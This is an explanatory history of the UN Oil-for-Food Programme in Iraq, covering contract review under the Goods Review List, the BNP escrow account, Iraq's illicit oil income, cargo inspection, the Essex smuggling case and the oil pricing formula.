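The committee had ten working days to approve the pump, approve it with conditions, deny it or ask for more information. If it did none of these, the pump counted as approved. The committee kept its existing decision procedures, so one government could still block a sale. But it now had to explain a refusal, and the supplier could ask it to reconsider based on new information. Members could also no longer delay a sale indefinitely by asking for more information. If the supplier did not reply within 90 days, the application became inactive, and after another 90 days it lapsed. Once the supplier replied, the committee had 20 working days to act, or the sale went through.

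The UN Security Council's draft of November 2001 had set no deadline for the committee. It had given everyone else less time than the final text did, with four working days for the UN experts and 60 days for suppliers to answer questions. It had also allowed any member to call an urgent meeting to consider revoking the procedures, a provision missing from the final text.

None of this applied to exports to Iraq outside the Programme, for which the committee kept the old no-objection procedure. *Letter dated 6 March 2003 from the Chairman* (Pleuger, 2003), the committee's annual report, lists 8,898 such applications in 2002. The committee approved 3,847, put 831 on hold and blocked 4,218, nearly half. Straw had said in November 2001 that there would soon be no sanctions on ordinary imports. This was true, at most, of goods Iraq paid for from the escrow account.

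### What happened to the applications?

The new procedure took effect in July 2002. By the end of December OIP had fully processed 4,563 applications worth $8.6 billion, according to Pleuger, and the experts had found listed items in 193 of them, worth $599 million. Besides heavy vehicles, these items included corrosion-resistant pumps, chemicals, respirators and veterinary vaccines.

The committee had decided 74 of the 193 cases by then. It denied 45 and rejected another 8, which together made up 72 per cent of the decided cases by number but only 47 per cent by value. Some UN diplomats had predicted this outcome by calling the GRL the "Goods Rejection List". The nickname was fair for the listed items, but at least 95 per cent of applications never reached the stage where a government could refuse them.

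The complaint that the list widened control beyond weapons of mass destruction is correct about the text, since more than half of the GRL concerned conventional arms. But American reviewers had already been holding contracts on those grounds. The list turned their unwritten standards into published thresholds, which suppliers could read before signing a contract and UN experts could apply without asking Washington. For most goods, control became looser, though the figures do not cover suppliers who saw their products on the list and never offered them to Iraq.

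OIP sorted the 2,202 contracts on hold in June into two groups. Category A, about 340 contracts by subtraction, held those that UNMOVIC had already identified as containing items on the 1051 list and some older ones that committee members had assessed in the same way. OIP returned these to the missions, and suppliers could resubmit them as new applications. The experts re-examined the other 1,860, known as category B.

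The experts cleared 969 previously held contracts and found listed items in another 119. Nearly nine in ten of the contracts on which they reached a finding therefore contained nothing on the list. That share overstates the case against the holds, because OIP had already sent back the contracts most likely to contain listed goods, and the experts may have cleared the simplest contracts first. They still had questions about 753 contracts worth almost $2.6 billion, compared with the $1.6 billion of goods they had cleared. About half of the old backlog, by value, was still unresolved six months after the reform began.

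Missing information also delayed new purchases. Suppliers still had to provide or clarify details for 265 of the humanitarian supply applications that OIP received in 2002. These were worth $870 million, while the 30 that the committee had refused were worth $66.5 million. Incomplete or inactive applications also far outnumbered refusals in the oil sector. The critics were right that incomplete applications had largely replaced holds as the cause of delay.

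This delay was better than a hold because the supplier could usually end it by filling in a form. Some of it was unavoidable, because the experts could not apply a threshold of 600 litres an hour without knowing how much a pump delivered. Still, the procedures set no limit on how many questions the experts could ask, and Iraqis waited longer for clean water when a Swedish or Chinese company did not reply.

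The reform also brought back a list of permitted goods. In September 2002 OIP proposed 5,991 items in twelve categories that it could approve without sending them to UNMOVIC and the IAEA. The committee accepted all but 103 in October, and OIP put the accepted items on its website as the "blue list". By the end of the year OIP had used the list to approve 198 applications worth $327 million, mostly for food and health supplies. The committee received copies of these approvals only for information.

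### Trucks and antibiotics: the changes of December 2002

On 4 December 2002 the Council renewed the Programme for another 180 days and gave itself until 3 January to adjust the list. It adopted the changes on 30 December in resolution 1454, by thirteen votes, with Russia and Syria abstaining. By then UN weapons inspectors had returned to Iraq and the United States was preparing for war. The changes added about 60 chemicals, drugs, electronic items and vehicles, according to Dawn's *Moscow opposes expansion of sanctions* (2002).

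The dispute was mainly about trucks. Under the new entry, a truck needed review if it had any one of several features, including all-wheel drive, a payload of 20 tons or more, a reinforced chassis or an engine of at least 370 horsepower. Many ordinary long-distance trucks of the time had engines that powerful, so a standard tractor unit for a water tanker could need review for its engine alone. The new entry also lowered the thresholds for low-bed trailers, which can carry tanks, from more than 30 tonnes' capacity and at least 3 metres' width in the 2001 proposal to 20 tonnes and 2 metres. A trailer also had to meet conditions on its height, axles, tyres and coupling.

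In March 2002, the United States had told the committee that Iraq was diverting trucks bought under the Programme to military use. Iraq denied this, and the committee could not agree on a response. In the December debate, Sergei Lavrov, the Russian ambassador, replied that Iraq needed the trucks for water, sanitation and oil refining, and that the committee was blocking virtually all requests for them. Russia had exports at stake, but his complaint is consistent with the committee's own figures. Heavy vehicles made up most of the listed items, and the committee had refused most of the listed items it considered. Dawn described the added goods as banned in principle. This was legally wrong, since the committee could approve them, but it was close to what happened with trucks in practice.

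The Council set quantity thresholds for some medicines and chemicals. Iraq could buy the antibiotics ciprofloxacin, doxycycline, gentamicin and streptomycin without the committee's approval up to a "consumption rate" based on normal civilian use, but needed approval for more. The same rule applied to organophosphate pesticides, concentrated atropine and several other products. Ciprofloxacin treats anthrax and atropine treats nerve-gas poisoning, so an army planning to use anthrax or nerve gas might stockpile them to protect its own soldiers. Hospitals need these drugs too, and no technical specification can distinguish a hospital's atropine from an army's, but a quantity threshold can at least reveal an order too large for the country's patients.

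The resolution also required UNMOVIC and the IAEA to record any order that seemed to exceed civilian needs and involved an item with a possible military use. The committee could ask Iraq to explain an apparent stockpile and ask OIP to investigate independently. Both provisions addressed a weakness of reviewing contracts one at a time, which is that a buyer can assemble a suspicious quantity from many harmless orders.

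Several delegations objected to the way the Council had made these changes. Syria's ambassador said he had not had time to examine such a technical list. France voted in favour but criticised how the negotiation had begun, and China said more time could have produced a better result. Russia obtained a commitment that future reviews would consider deletions as well as additions.

The consumption rates had little time to take effect. The resolution gave the Secretary-General 60 days, until the end of February 2003, to work them out, and the invasion of Iraq began about three weeks after that deadline.

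## How did the escrow account control Iraq's money, and how much escaped it?

The contract reviews could limit what Iraq bought only if Iraq had no money outside the escrow account. The Security Council therefore made oil buyers pay into the account, and $64.2 billion passed through it between 1996 and 2003. Iraq never had direct access to this money, but during the same years it took in about $10.2 billion outside the account, mostly by selling oil to its neighbours. The Council's members knew about this trade and did little to stop it.

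### Following $100 of oil

In June 1996 the Secretary-General, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, chose Banque Nationale de Paris (BNP), a French bank that became BNP Paribas in 2000, to hold the account. The Independent Inquiry Committee found that politics had influenced the choice and that the choice broke the UN's rules. BNP's New York branch managed the account.

Suppose a refinery bought $100 of oil from Iraq's State Oil Marketing Organization (SOMO). Its bank issued a letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay once the seller presents documents proving that it has shipped the goods. The letter named the UN account, instead of SOMO, as the recipient of the money. BNP in New York then confirmed the letter, adding its own promise to pay. The UN's oil overseers, the experts who advised the 661 Committee on prices, approved a contract only if it gave the details of such a letter. A tanker could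 then load the oil at Ceyhan in Turkey or at Mina al-Bakr, a platform in the Gulf, and the refinery's bank paid the $100 into the account.

The UN then divided the money. In the later years, $59 went to purchases for central and southern Iraq and $13 to purchases for the Kurdish north. Another $25 compensated victims of the invasion of Kuwait, $2.20 paid for the UN's administration and 80 cents for weapons inspection. In the early years compensation had taken $30, and the centre and south received $53. (The early shares add up to only $99 because of rounding.)

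Iraq's ministries could spend only the $59, and only on approved contracts. After the water pumps from the earlier example were approved, BNP issued a second letter of credit, payable to the Swedish manufacturer. The manufacturer shipped the pumps, border inspectors confirmed their arrival, and BNP paid the manufacturer from the account, so no Iraqi official ever handled the money.

BNP earned an estimated $173 million in fees, or about 27 cents for every $100 of oil. The inquiry thought the amount fair.

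### What the account could not control

The account did its basic job well. The inquiry did not criticize how BNP received the oil money, looked after it or paid suppliers. Iraq could not use the money for soldiers' pay or weapons, and BNP could not use it to pay a supplier whose contract was on hold.

But BNP paid and collected whatever price the approved contract stated, and it had no duty to check whether that price was genuine. Suppose Iraq sold $100 of oil for $98. The buyer could pass part of the $2 to Baghdad as a surcharge, and the account would still match the contract. A supplier could also charge $110 for $100 of goods and hand back $10 as a kickback. Kickbacks did more direct damage because they came out of the account and reduced what Iraq could buy for its people.

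Money from oil that Iraq sold without telling the UN never entered the escrow account. The inspection companies checked only Programme cargoes and had no instructions to report others.

### BNP and the hidden buyers

BNP's contract with the UN also allowed the bank to issue letters of credit for oil buyers. Its offices issued 72 per cent of the letters used to buy Iraqi oil, worth about $45.7 billion, and more than half of these came from Geneva. BNP was therefore working both for the UN and for most of the companies that paid the UN. The Independent Inquiry Committee's *Manipulation of the Oil-for-Food Programme by the Iraqi Regime* (2005) concluded that these roles conflicted.

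The conflict arose because Iraq sold much of its oil to small companies with little credit and no experience of chartering tankers. An established oil trader would finance such a purchase and take the oil. While Iraq was demanding surcharges, a company other than the buyer financed at least three-quarters of all letters of credit. Many of these companies asked BNP Geneva to keep their names out of the documents. BNP Geneva agreed, and told neither the UN nor its colleagues in New York.

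In one 2002 case, the official buyer was ACTEC, a Russian company that shared an oil allocation with the Russian Communist Party. Glencore, a Swiss commodities trader, financed the purchase and took over all of ACTEC's rights to the oil. It told BNP three times in one request that its name must not appear. SOMO's contract barred a buyer from transferring its rights without the 661 Committee's approval, which nobody sought. After the UN had received its money, ACTEC paid $1.19 million in surcharges in cash at the Iraqi embassy in Moscow.

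BNP's New York branch, which held the UN's account, handled a similar case in 2001. Texaco financed oil that SOMO had sold to Bulf, a Romanian company, and asked for the letters of credit to be in Bulf's name. Texaco got Bulf's written assurance that it had paid no surcharge, but according to SOMO's records, Bulf's side paid $490,790 in surcharges.

BNP defended itself by arguing that Swiss secrecy law prevented its Geneva office from sharing clients' details, that it had broken no specific provision of its contract, and that the UN already knew traders were involved. The Independent Inquiry Committee replied that BNP could have asked its clients for permission to disclose their names, as it later did for the inquiry. The committee also thought the hidden transfers were plainly inconsistent with a contract meant to make each sale transparent.

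The third argument is the strongest. In February 2001 the oil overseers told the 661 Committee that most contract holders were little-known intermediaries, and that two companies now typically stood between SOMO and the refinery, each wanting a profit. The committee did not act, so it might have ignored a warning from BNP too. But the overseers could describe only the general pattern, whereas BNP knew which company was behind each letter of credit it issued. Russia was arguing at the time that there was no evidence of surcharges, and other governments would have learned from BNP's files whom to question.

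BNP also transferred some of the surcharges. The inquiry traced about $10 million through customers' accounts at BNP's offices, mostly in Geneva, and found no sign that the bank had stopped any payment. BNP's staff knew that Iraq was demanding surcharges, but the inquiry had no evidence that they recognised these payments as surcharges. The $10 million was about 4 per cent of all surcharges, so better checks at BNP alone would not have ended the scheme.

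### How much did Iraq take?

The Independent Inquiry Committee published the most detailed estimate of Iraq's illicit income, in millions of dollars:

| Source of income | Before the Programme, 1991–1996 | During the Programme, 1997–2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Oil sales to Jordan | 2,599.8 | 3,376.6 |
| Oil sales to Syria | none recorded | 3,132.1 |
| Oil sales to Turkey | none recorded | 806.7 |
| Oil sales to Egypt | none recorded | 44.8 |
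| Oil sales to private buyers | none recorded | 1,030.4 |
| **All trade outside the Programme** | **2,599.8** | **8,390.4** |
| Surcharges on oil | not applicable | 228.8 |
| After-sales-service fees on goods | not applicable | 1,055.9 |
| Inland transportation fees on goods | not applicable | 527.5 |
| **All payments on Programme contracts** | **not applicable** | **1,812.2** |
| **Total** | **2,599.8** | **10,202.6** |

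More than four-fifths of Iraq's illicit income during the Programme came from trade that the UN's contract reviewers and bankers never handled. Iraq sold 3.43 billion barrels of oil through the Programme and had about 642 million more available for smuggling, so roughly one exported barrel in six bypassed the escrow account.

The figures for surcharges are the most reliable, since SOMO kept detailed records and the inquiry could confirm nearly all the payments. For after-sales-service fees, the inquiry had records of only about $198 million in payments and estimated the rest. It applied the average rate that ministries had charged, 10.21 per cent, to contracts for which it had no information, then reduced the result because Iraq had collected only about 84 per cent of what it charged. A month later, it lowered its estimate for these fees slightly, to $1.02 billion. The figures for trade outside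 the Programme come from SOMO, and the inquiry could not check them against the neighbours' records. Jordan, Syria and Turkey confirmed that they had made trade agreements with Iraq but declined to provide details.

The total also overstates how much money Iraq could spend freely. The $8.4 billion is the value of the oil sold, and Iraq received only about $3.2 billion of it in cash. Most of the rest came as goods, and customers may still have owed some of it when the regime fell. The cash and the $1.8 billion from Programme contracts add up to about $5 billion over six years. The goods still mattered because no UN official had reviewed them.

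Other investigators reached different totals, partly because they covered different periods. The Iraq Survey Group, the US-led body that searched Iraq for prohibited weapons after the invasion, estimated about $11 billion from 1990 to 2003. This looks close to the inquiry's $10.2 billion, but the inquiry's total for 1991 to 2003 is $12.8 billion. Sharon Otterman's *Iraq: Oil for Food Scandal*, a summary published by the Council on Foreign Relations, gives the Survey Group's breakdown:

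- about $8 billion from trade with Jordan, Turkey, Egypt and Syria
- $1.2 billion from private oil sales
- $1.5 billion from kickbacks
- $228 million from surcharges

The two investigations nearly agree on the last three items but differ by about $2 billion on trade with the neighbours. For that trade, the inquiry used a table that SOMO supplied in August 2005, eleven months after the Survey Group reported. Otterman's opening paragraph gives $10.9 billion as the income from smuggling alone and adds $1.7 billion for kickbacks and surcharges. This is misleading, because her own breakdown already includes them in the $10.9 billion.

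Other estimates, such as a US Senate subcommittee's 2004 figure of more than $21 billion, counted income that the Independent Inquiry Committee could not verify. Some investigators assumed that Iraq had profited by buying substandard goods at full price, and others that it had collected kickbacks on goods for the Kurdish north. The inquiry found anecdotes about poor goods but no evidence of an organised scheme. It thought kickbacks in the north highly improbable, because UN agencies had negotiated most of those contracts without Iraq's involvement.

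### How did trade outside the Programme grow?

Iraq's sales outside the Programme rose from $665 million in 1997 to nearly $2.5 billion in 2002. SOMO's yearly figures, in millions of dollars, show that Syria accounted for most of the increase:

| Year | Jordan | Syria | Turkey | Private buyers | Total, including Egypt | Received in cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 653 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 665 | 403 |
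| 1998 | 332 | 0 | 0 | 17 | 349 | 83 |
| 1999 | 420 | 0 | 0 | 237 | 657 | 216 |
| 2000 | 687 | 197 | 98 | 396 | 1,379 | 505 |
| 2001 | 510 | 1,131 | 282 | 183 | 2,111 | 777 |
| 2002 | 623 | 1,350 | 373 | 99 | 2,484 | 1,028 |
| January–March 2003 | 151 | 454 | 53 | 87 | 745 | 226 |

Most of this growth came after December 1999, when the Council removed the limit on how much oil Iraq could sell through the Programme. Iraq no longer needed to smuggle to sell more oil, but it kept smuggling to control the proceeds, and accepted a lower price to do so. Between January 2000 and March 2003 it sold 326 million barrels of crude outside the Programme for $5.3 billion. The same oil would have earned $7.1 billion at Programme prices.

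Because of how the escrow money was divided, Baghdad gained more by selling oil to its neighbours than by selling it through the Programme. If Iraq sold $100 of oil through the Programme, it could order $59 of goods for the centre and south, subject to review. If it sold the same oil to a neighbour at the average discount, it received about $75 in cash and goods without any review. The neighbours also gained, since they paid about a quarter less than the Programme price.

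Jordan had the oldest arrangement and the most sympathetic case. It asked the 661 Committee for permission to import Iraqi oil under Article 50 of the UN Charter, which lets a country consult the Security Council when sanctions on another state cause it special economic problems. The committee neither approved nor refused the request but "took note" of Jordan's intention, and Jordan treated this as sufficient cover to buy nearly $6 billion of oil between 1991 and 2003. For most of that time it paid partly in goods, which the UN made no real effort to monitor, but by September 2002 it had abandoned barter and was paying cash. According to the Independent Inquiry Committee, Jordan also lapsed in reporting its imports to the 661 Committee, which did not respond.

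Turkey bought oil that crossed its border from the Kurdish area of northern Iraq. In 1996 it too asked for permission under Article 50. The committee postponed the question for several years and then dropped it from the agenda. In January 2000 Turkey signed a trade protocol with Iraq that set terms for trade outside the Programme. SOMO recorded no sales to Turkey before that year, despite widespread reports of smuggling across the border. Its figures therefore probably understate the earlier trade or include part of it under private buyers.

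An old pipeline, closed since the early 1980s, ran from Iraq's northern oilfields through Syria to the Mediterranean. Iraq asked in 1996 to export Programme oil through it, but the Council approved only the routes through Turkey and the Gulf. In 2000 Iraq and Syria signed a protocol and repaired the pipeline, which reopened that November. A pipeline can carry far more oil than trucks at a lower cost, and within months Syria had become Iraq's largest illegal customer.

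Smuggling by sea, by contrast, declined because American and allied warships patrolled the Gulf, chairmen of the 661 Committee lobbied the countries along the smuggling route, and Iran cooperated. It never stopped, however. SOMO's sales to private buyers also fell by three-quarters between 2000 and 2002, although this category may include buyers on land.

### Why did the 661 Committee not stop it?

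The committee knew that the Syrian pipeline had reopened, because newspapers reported it and members raised it in meetings. But the rules did not require the committee to investigate a reported violation unless it involved arms, and the committee could act only by consensus. Its members could not even agree to send Syria a letter asking about the pipeline.

The main obstacle was that the permanent members objected to different smugglers. Russia and France were reluctant to act against Syria, while the United States opposed Syria's trade with Iraq but tolerated Jordan's and Turkey's. American interests probably explain much of the difference, since Jordan had made peace with Israel in 1994 and Turkey hosted the American and British aircraft that patrolled northern Iraq. There was also a humanitarian argument for leniency towards Jordan, whose economy depended on Iraqi oil. But an open exemption,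 with limits and inspections, would have met Jordan's needs and given the UN a record of what Iraq received in return. By tolerating unmonitored trade with its own partners, the United States made its complaints about Syria much easier to dismiss.

Two attempts to bring the trade under control failed. In 1999 Britain and the Netherlands proposed including Turkey's trade in the Programme, but other Council members did not support them. The "smart sanctions" plan of 2001 included border controls, but Russia, China and France opposed them, and Iraq's neighbours had by then grown used to trading freely. Iraq's sales outside the Programme exceeded $2.1 billion that year, so Jordan, Syria and Turkey stood to lose a large supply of cheap oil.

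Syria joined the Security Council, and therefore the 661 Committee, in January 2002. Because the committee decided by consensus, Syria could now block any inquiry into its own pipeline, which earned Iraq $1.35 billion that year.

The exception to the better record at sea came in the weeks before the 2003 invasion, when tankers loaded several million barrels of oil at Khor al-Amaya, an Iraqi Gulf terminal that the Council had not approved for exports. The shipments were part of a deal involving Jordan. US Senate investigators reported in 2005 that American officials had known about the shipments and decided not to stop them.

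## Who checked the goods and oil that crossed Iraq's border?

Three private companies checked the Programme's cargoes for the UN. Saybolt, a Dutch firm, measured the oil that left Iraq. Lloyd's Register, a British firm, and later Cotecna, a Swiss one, confirmed that approved goods had arrived. Suppliers received payment from the escrow account only after this confirmation, known as authentication. The Independent Inquiry Committee found no sign that any of the three companies systematically broke its contract, but the contracts were narrow. Once goods had passed the border, only a small team of UN observers followed them.

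### At the border post

Lloyd's signed its contract on 30 August 1996 and worked until January 1999, when Cotecna took over. The inspectors worked at the land crossings of Zakho on the Turkish border, Trebil on the Jordanian border and Al-Waleed on the Syrian border, and at the port of Umm Qasr on the Gulf. Bulk cargoes such as grain went straight to Umm Qasr by ship. Most containers went first to Dubai or the nearby port of Jebel Ali, according to a notice the UN Office of the Iraq Programme issued to suppliers after the 2003 invasion.

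Suppose the Swedish pumps from the earlier example reached Trebil by lorry. An inspector would compare the cargo with the shipping documents and the 661 Committee's approval papers for the contract. If everything matched, the inspector would record the confirmation on copies of the approval letter and the invoice and notify the UN, which would then pay the manufacturer. A supplier who sent too few pumps, or none, risked not being paid. This was the strongest feature of the system, because it gave companies a financial reason to deliver what they had promised.

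The UN's agreement with Iraq also allowed inspectors to weigh and count goods, take samples and, if necessary, send them to a laboratory. In practice they used these methods mainly for food. Pruniaux, who had been the Cotecna executive responsible for the Middle East, told US senators in *Testimony of André E. Pruniaux* that the UN's procedures required "documentary control" at the four entry points, and that the traditional inspection techniques in the contracts mostly concerned food arriving in bulk at Umm Qasr. His role gave him an interest in describing the company's duties narrowly, but the inquiry also described the work as commercial inspection, meant only to confirm that goods matched their contracts.

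### What the inspectors could not do

The inspectors were responsible only for Programme cargoes, although several told the inquiry that smuggling was widespread and obvious. An inspector at Trebil had no right to search a lorry carrying goods that Jordan had bartered for oil. As a result, the UN learned almost nothing from its trained staff at the main crossings about the trade that earned Iraq most of its illicit income.

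The inspectors also could not stop a shipment. They could only withhold authentication, which hurt the supplier but did not keep the goods out of Iraq. Jean Azouri, who worked for both Lloyd's and Cotecna, told the inquiry that OIP made the final decisions on authentication, and other inspectors also complained that they lacked independence from OIP.

The inspectors did not check contract prices against market prices either. They compared the goods with the contract, and if the goods arrived as described, authentication released the full contract price, including any kickback hidden in it.

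### How good were the inspections?

The evidence on this is limited. The inquiry did not fully review any of the three companies, because it lacked time and money and because Saybolt stopped cooperating. It interviewed former inspectors, read the companies' files and relied partly on audits by the UN's Office of Internal Oversight Services.

The auditors' report on Lloyd's was the most critical of the inspections themselves. They found that the company had sometimes not independently verified bulk cargo or tested medicines and vaccines, and that some laboratory results had taken far too long. These faults are serious because counting boxes does not show whether a vaccine works, but the auditors did not describe them as pervasive and found no fraud. They also criticised OIP for accepting Lloyd's invoices without enough documentation, which may have led it to overpay.

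The auditors' review of Cotecna focused on administration. The company had fewer staff in place than its contract required, and OIP did not properly check its attendance records. OIP had also agreed to extra costs before the work began and to further increases later. The auditors reported no faulty inspections, but an audit of staffing and prices was unlikely to find any.

The nine former Cotecna inspectors whom the inquiry interviewed described faulty equipment and too few staff. One of them, Arthur Ventham, had told a US Senate subcommittee in February 2005 that the company was badly managed, trained its inspectors poorly and fell short of industry best practice. He also said he knew of no inspector who had taken or been offered a bribe. *Senate Hearing 109-43* lists another of the nine, Milan Radenovic, as Cotecna's contract manager, so the complaints did not come only from people who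 had left the company.

One of Cotecna's authentications remains in doubt. The company confirmed the arrival of two tugboats, together worth more than $7 million, which the supplier was said to have delivered a few days before the invasion of March 2003. Cotecna defended its decision, but the inquiry ran out of time to settle the matter and passed its evidence to the UN's auditors.

The audits came too late to improve much. The auditors reported on Lloyd's in July 1999, six months after it left Iraq, and on Saybolt in July 2002, almost six years after it started work. Their report on Cotecna is dated 8 April 2003, the day before American troops took central Baghdad. The Independent Inquiry Committee blamed a general weakness at the UN, where managers could steer auditors away from a subject and often did not act on critical findings.

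### Measuring the oil

Saybolt had a simpler task than Cotecna. It had to verify the quality and quantity of every Programme cargo loaded at Ceyhan and Mina al-Bakr. The UN paid the company more than $31 million, or about one cent for each barrel that Iraq sold through the Programme. That sum also covered a second contract, from June 2000, to monitor oil-industry spare parts inside Iraq.

At Ceyhan, flow meters recorded how much oil passed through the pipes, so Saybolt's inspectors could check their own figures against an independent one. Mina al-Bakr had no meters. An inspector there had to measure the oil on board after the tanker was loaded and calculate the quantity, a method known as gauging. The UN therefore had only the word of Saybolt's inspectors for how much oil had left the platform. It had known this from the start, because a technical mission had examined Iraq's export facilities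 in June 1996. Meters would have cost money and needed maintenance on an offshore platform, but without them one dishonest inspector could defeat the system.

### The *Essex*

On 16 May 2001, the tanker *Essex* loaded 1.8 million UN-approved barrels of oil at Mina al-Bakr, then more than 200,000 additional barrels without the UN's knowledge. It did the same on 27 August.

According to the Independent Inquiry Committee, the scheme began as compensation for a cancelled sale. In December 1999 SOMO withdrew a contract from Trafigura, a large commodities trader, which had already hired a ship and lost more than $690,000. In early 2001 Jean-Paul Cayre, the head of the French oil services company Ibex, and a business partner of Trafigura went to Baghdad to discuss the loss. Iraqi officials first offered cheaper oil, then suggested smuggling. Ibex would buy ordinary Programme cargoes, and the tanker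 would take on extra oil. Iraq would keep 80 per cent of the proceeds from the extra oil, and Ibex would keep the rest.

When the approved oil was on board, Saybolt's team leader, Armando Oliveira, gauged the cargo with an Iraqi loading master and a Trafigura representative. Loading then resumed, and a second gauging gave the new total. The extra oil had its own bill of lading, the document that records a cargo, in the name of a Bahamian company that Trafigura owned. Trafigura paid for this oil separately, and about €9.4 million from the two loads reached SOMO's account at a bank in Beirut instead of the escrow account.

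Iraq's former oil minister, Amer Rashid, told the inquiry that SOMO had bribed Oliveira to ignore the extra loading. The inquiry concluded from Iraqi letters and bank records that Oliveira had received $105,819, a little more than 1 per cent of what Iraq earned. He denied taking any money or knowing about the scheme at the time, but Saybolt did not contest the finding. Trafigura claimed to be a victim of Cayre and the Iraqi government. Cayre said in a court statement that Trafigura had sent him a false shipping invoice for $379,650 to collect its share of the profit on the first load. Trafigura denied this.

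The tanker's captain, Theofanis Chiladakis, rather than any UN check, exposed the scheme by writing to one of the UN's oil overseers and enclosing both sets of bills of lading. Comparing the approved quantity with what the two American buyers received in the summer would have revealed the first load, since they paid for about two million barrels from a ship approved to carry 1.8 million.

The UN then handled the warning badly. The overseer received the letter on 9 October 2001 and shared it that day with OIP and Peter Boks, Saybolt's chief executive. Saybolt investigated its own inspector and cleared him within eight days, based largely on his denials. Benon Sevan, the head of OIP, informed Iraq's ambassador on 19 October and waited for his reply before telling the 661 Committee on 24 October. A week later a UN lawyer, Bruce Rashkow, warned Sevan that the UN itself had a duty to investigate,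 including Saybolt's conduct, but OIP simply adopted Saybolt's conclusions.

The second cargo was easier to deal with because it was still at sea. Authorities in Curaçao prevented the *Essex* from unloading on 24 October, and the committee discussed a payment by Trafigura to the escrow account for the smuggled oil. It also asked six governments to investigate the companies involved, but none had brought charges by October 2005. The second part of the bribe, $19,700, dates from March 2002, months after Saybolt had cleared Oliveira. He kept his job until February 2005, when Saybolt suspended him because of new evidence and he resigned.

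Without evidence from Saybolt's current employees, it is impossible to tell whether the captain of the *Essex* exposed the only case of such loading or one of several. The €9.4 million was less than 1 per cent of what SOMO recorded from private buyers outside the Programme, and the inquiry found no evidence that other Saybolt staff were involved. But the inquiry could speak to only two former Saybolt inspectors, and the company refused interviews with up to ten current employees, saying that it had reached "the financial limits of its cooperation".

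Boks, who headed Saybolt, the firm that monitored Iraq's exports, also had a conflict of interest. During a visit to Baghdad in December 1999, he recommended Petroplus, a Dutch oil company and private client of Saybolt, to Rashid as a buyer. SOMO allocated Petroplus 1.5 million barrels in that phase and another 1.5 million in the next, and recorded on its list that Boks had nominated the company. In his first two interviews with the inquiry, he denied any part in the allocation. He admitted speaking to Rashid only in the third, after investigators had shown him the list. The inquiry found no evidence that he had profited or that Saybolt had measured less carefully as a result. OIP later relied on him to investigate the *Essex*.

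### Following goods inside Iraq

After authentication, responsibility passed to the UN's Humanitarian Coordinator in Baghdad, who reported to the head of OIP. The coordinator ran a team of observers, about 150 of them international staff, who visited warehouses, ration shops and other places where Programme goods should have been. Specialists from the UN agencies tracked supplies in their own fields, such as health or farming.

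The international observers were too few to follow everything. Iraq's contracts for the second half of 2000 alone contained more than 1,200 items for each observer. Their main purpose was humanitarian. They reported on whether supplies were adequate and reached people fairly, which required visits to a sample of shops and clinics. To prove that Iraq had not misused a particular machine, an observer would have had to find that machine repeatedly.

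How well this worked depended on the goods. Chlorine canisters were easy to track, and a generator bolted to the floor of a pumping station was easy to find a year later. Trucks were harder to monitor because they could be anywhere, and their drivers could always claim to be on ministry business.

Most of the diversion that the inquiry documented involved trucks and other vehicles, which civilian ministries ordered on behalf of military and intelligence bodies. Such an order could pass every earlier check because everything in its documents except the named user could be accurate. If a civilian ministry bought 50 pickup trucks for an intelligence service, the customs expert would see a normal price, the inspector at Trebil would count 50 trucks, and BNP would pay the supplier.

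The finding supports the American complaint of March 2002 about Programme trucks and helps explain why Washington refused so many heavy vehicles later that year. It does not justify holds on goods that stayed where Iraq installed them, such as pipes or treatment equipment, because observer visits were a realistic safeguard for those.

The coordinators' contacts with suppliers also raised concern. Hans von Sponeck, a former coordinator, had extensive dealings with Programme contractors very soon after he left the UN. Another, Tun Myat, responded to requests for help from a contractor in his home country. The Independent Inquiry Committee found that neither had broken UN staff rules, but it thought the rules on work after leaving the UN were too weak.

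### How the companies won their contracts

The UN broke its own competition rules when it chose Saybolt and Lloyd's in August 1996, as it had when it chose BNP to hold the escrow account. The inquiry found that officials had chosen Lloyd's over a cheaper French bidder for political reasons, since a French bank already had the account. It found no corruption in Lloyd's work. But the choice showed companies and governments that the UN would award the Programme's contracts partly by nationality, as Iraq did when it sold its oil.

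Cotecna's contract, signed on 31 December 1998, caused a larger scandal because the company had employed Kojo Annan, the Secretary-General's son. Cotecna had offered the lowest price. The inquiry found no evidence that Kofi Annan had influenced the award, and not enough evidence to conclude that he had known about Cotecna's bid. It criticised Kojo more strongly, because he had kept receiving money from the company for years after the award and had helped to hide this. It also criticised the Secretary-General for accepting a hasty internal check when the press reported the connection in January 1999. It thought that Cotecna's contract would probably not have been renewed if there had been a proper investigation.

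The inquiry left questions about one series of payments unresolved. On 3 March 1999 a Cotecna company paid $135,000 into each of two accounts at a Geneva bank. One belonged to Michael Wilson, a Cotecna executive close to Kojo Annan, and the other to a senior official of the World Intellectual Property Organization, a UN agency. Both accounts had been opened in December 1998, the month Cotecna won the UN contract. In May 2001, 20,000 Swiss francs went from Wilson's account to a junior football club in which Kojo Annan had invested, with a note that the money was for "Mr. Annan".

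Cotecna said the two payments were a fee for help in winning an inspection contract in Tanzania, which it had signed that January, but it had no written agreement to prove this. Wilson said he could not remember the details. The explanation is possible, and other companies had also paid into the accounts, including some that had worked on the renovation of the agency's headquarters. The inquiry could not connect the payments to the Iraq contract and referred the evidence to other investigators.

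## How did Iraq skim its oil sales, and did retroactive pricing stop it?

Iraq also made money from oil cargoes that the UN had approved and Saybolt had measured correctly. It sold the oil slightly below the market price, which gave buyers an unusually large profit, and from autumn 2000 it demanded part of that profit as a surcharge. In two years buyers paid Iraq about $229 million outside the escrow account. The United States and Britain responded in October 2001 with retroactive pricing, which meant approving prices only after tankers had loaded. Iraq dropped the surcharge eleven months later, by which time the dispute had cost the Programme many times more than Iraq had collected.

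### The monthly price formula

SOMO could choose its customers, but the 661 Committee had to approve its prices. The committee relied on the oil overseers, whose task was to make sure that Iraq sold at fair market value. The overseers read trade publications and asked oil industry contacts about prices. Towards the end of each month they negotiated a formula with SOMO for the next month's sales, usually by telephone, and then recommended a formula to the committee.

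According to the Independent Inquiry Committee, the formula began with the price of a widely traded crude. This benchmark was West Texas Intermediate for cargoes going to the United States, Dated Brent for Europe, and an average of Oman and Dubai crude for the Far East. The formula applied a discount that reflected the quality of Iraq's oil, the demand for it and the distance to the buyer. The result was the official selling price, which the buyer paid into the escrow account. The benchmark moved with the market, so the overseers and SOMO bargained over the discount. If the discount was a few cents too large, every buyer made a few extra cents on each barrel.

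Some discount was reasonable, so the overseers could not treat every low price as evidence of fraud. Iraq had to win back customers after six years without legal exports, the Security Council renewed the Programme for only 180 days at a time, and the quality of the oil may have declined.

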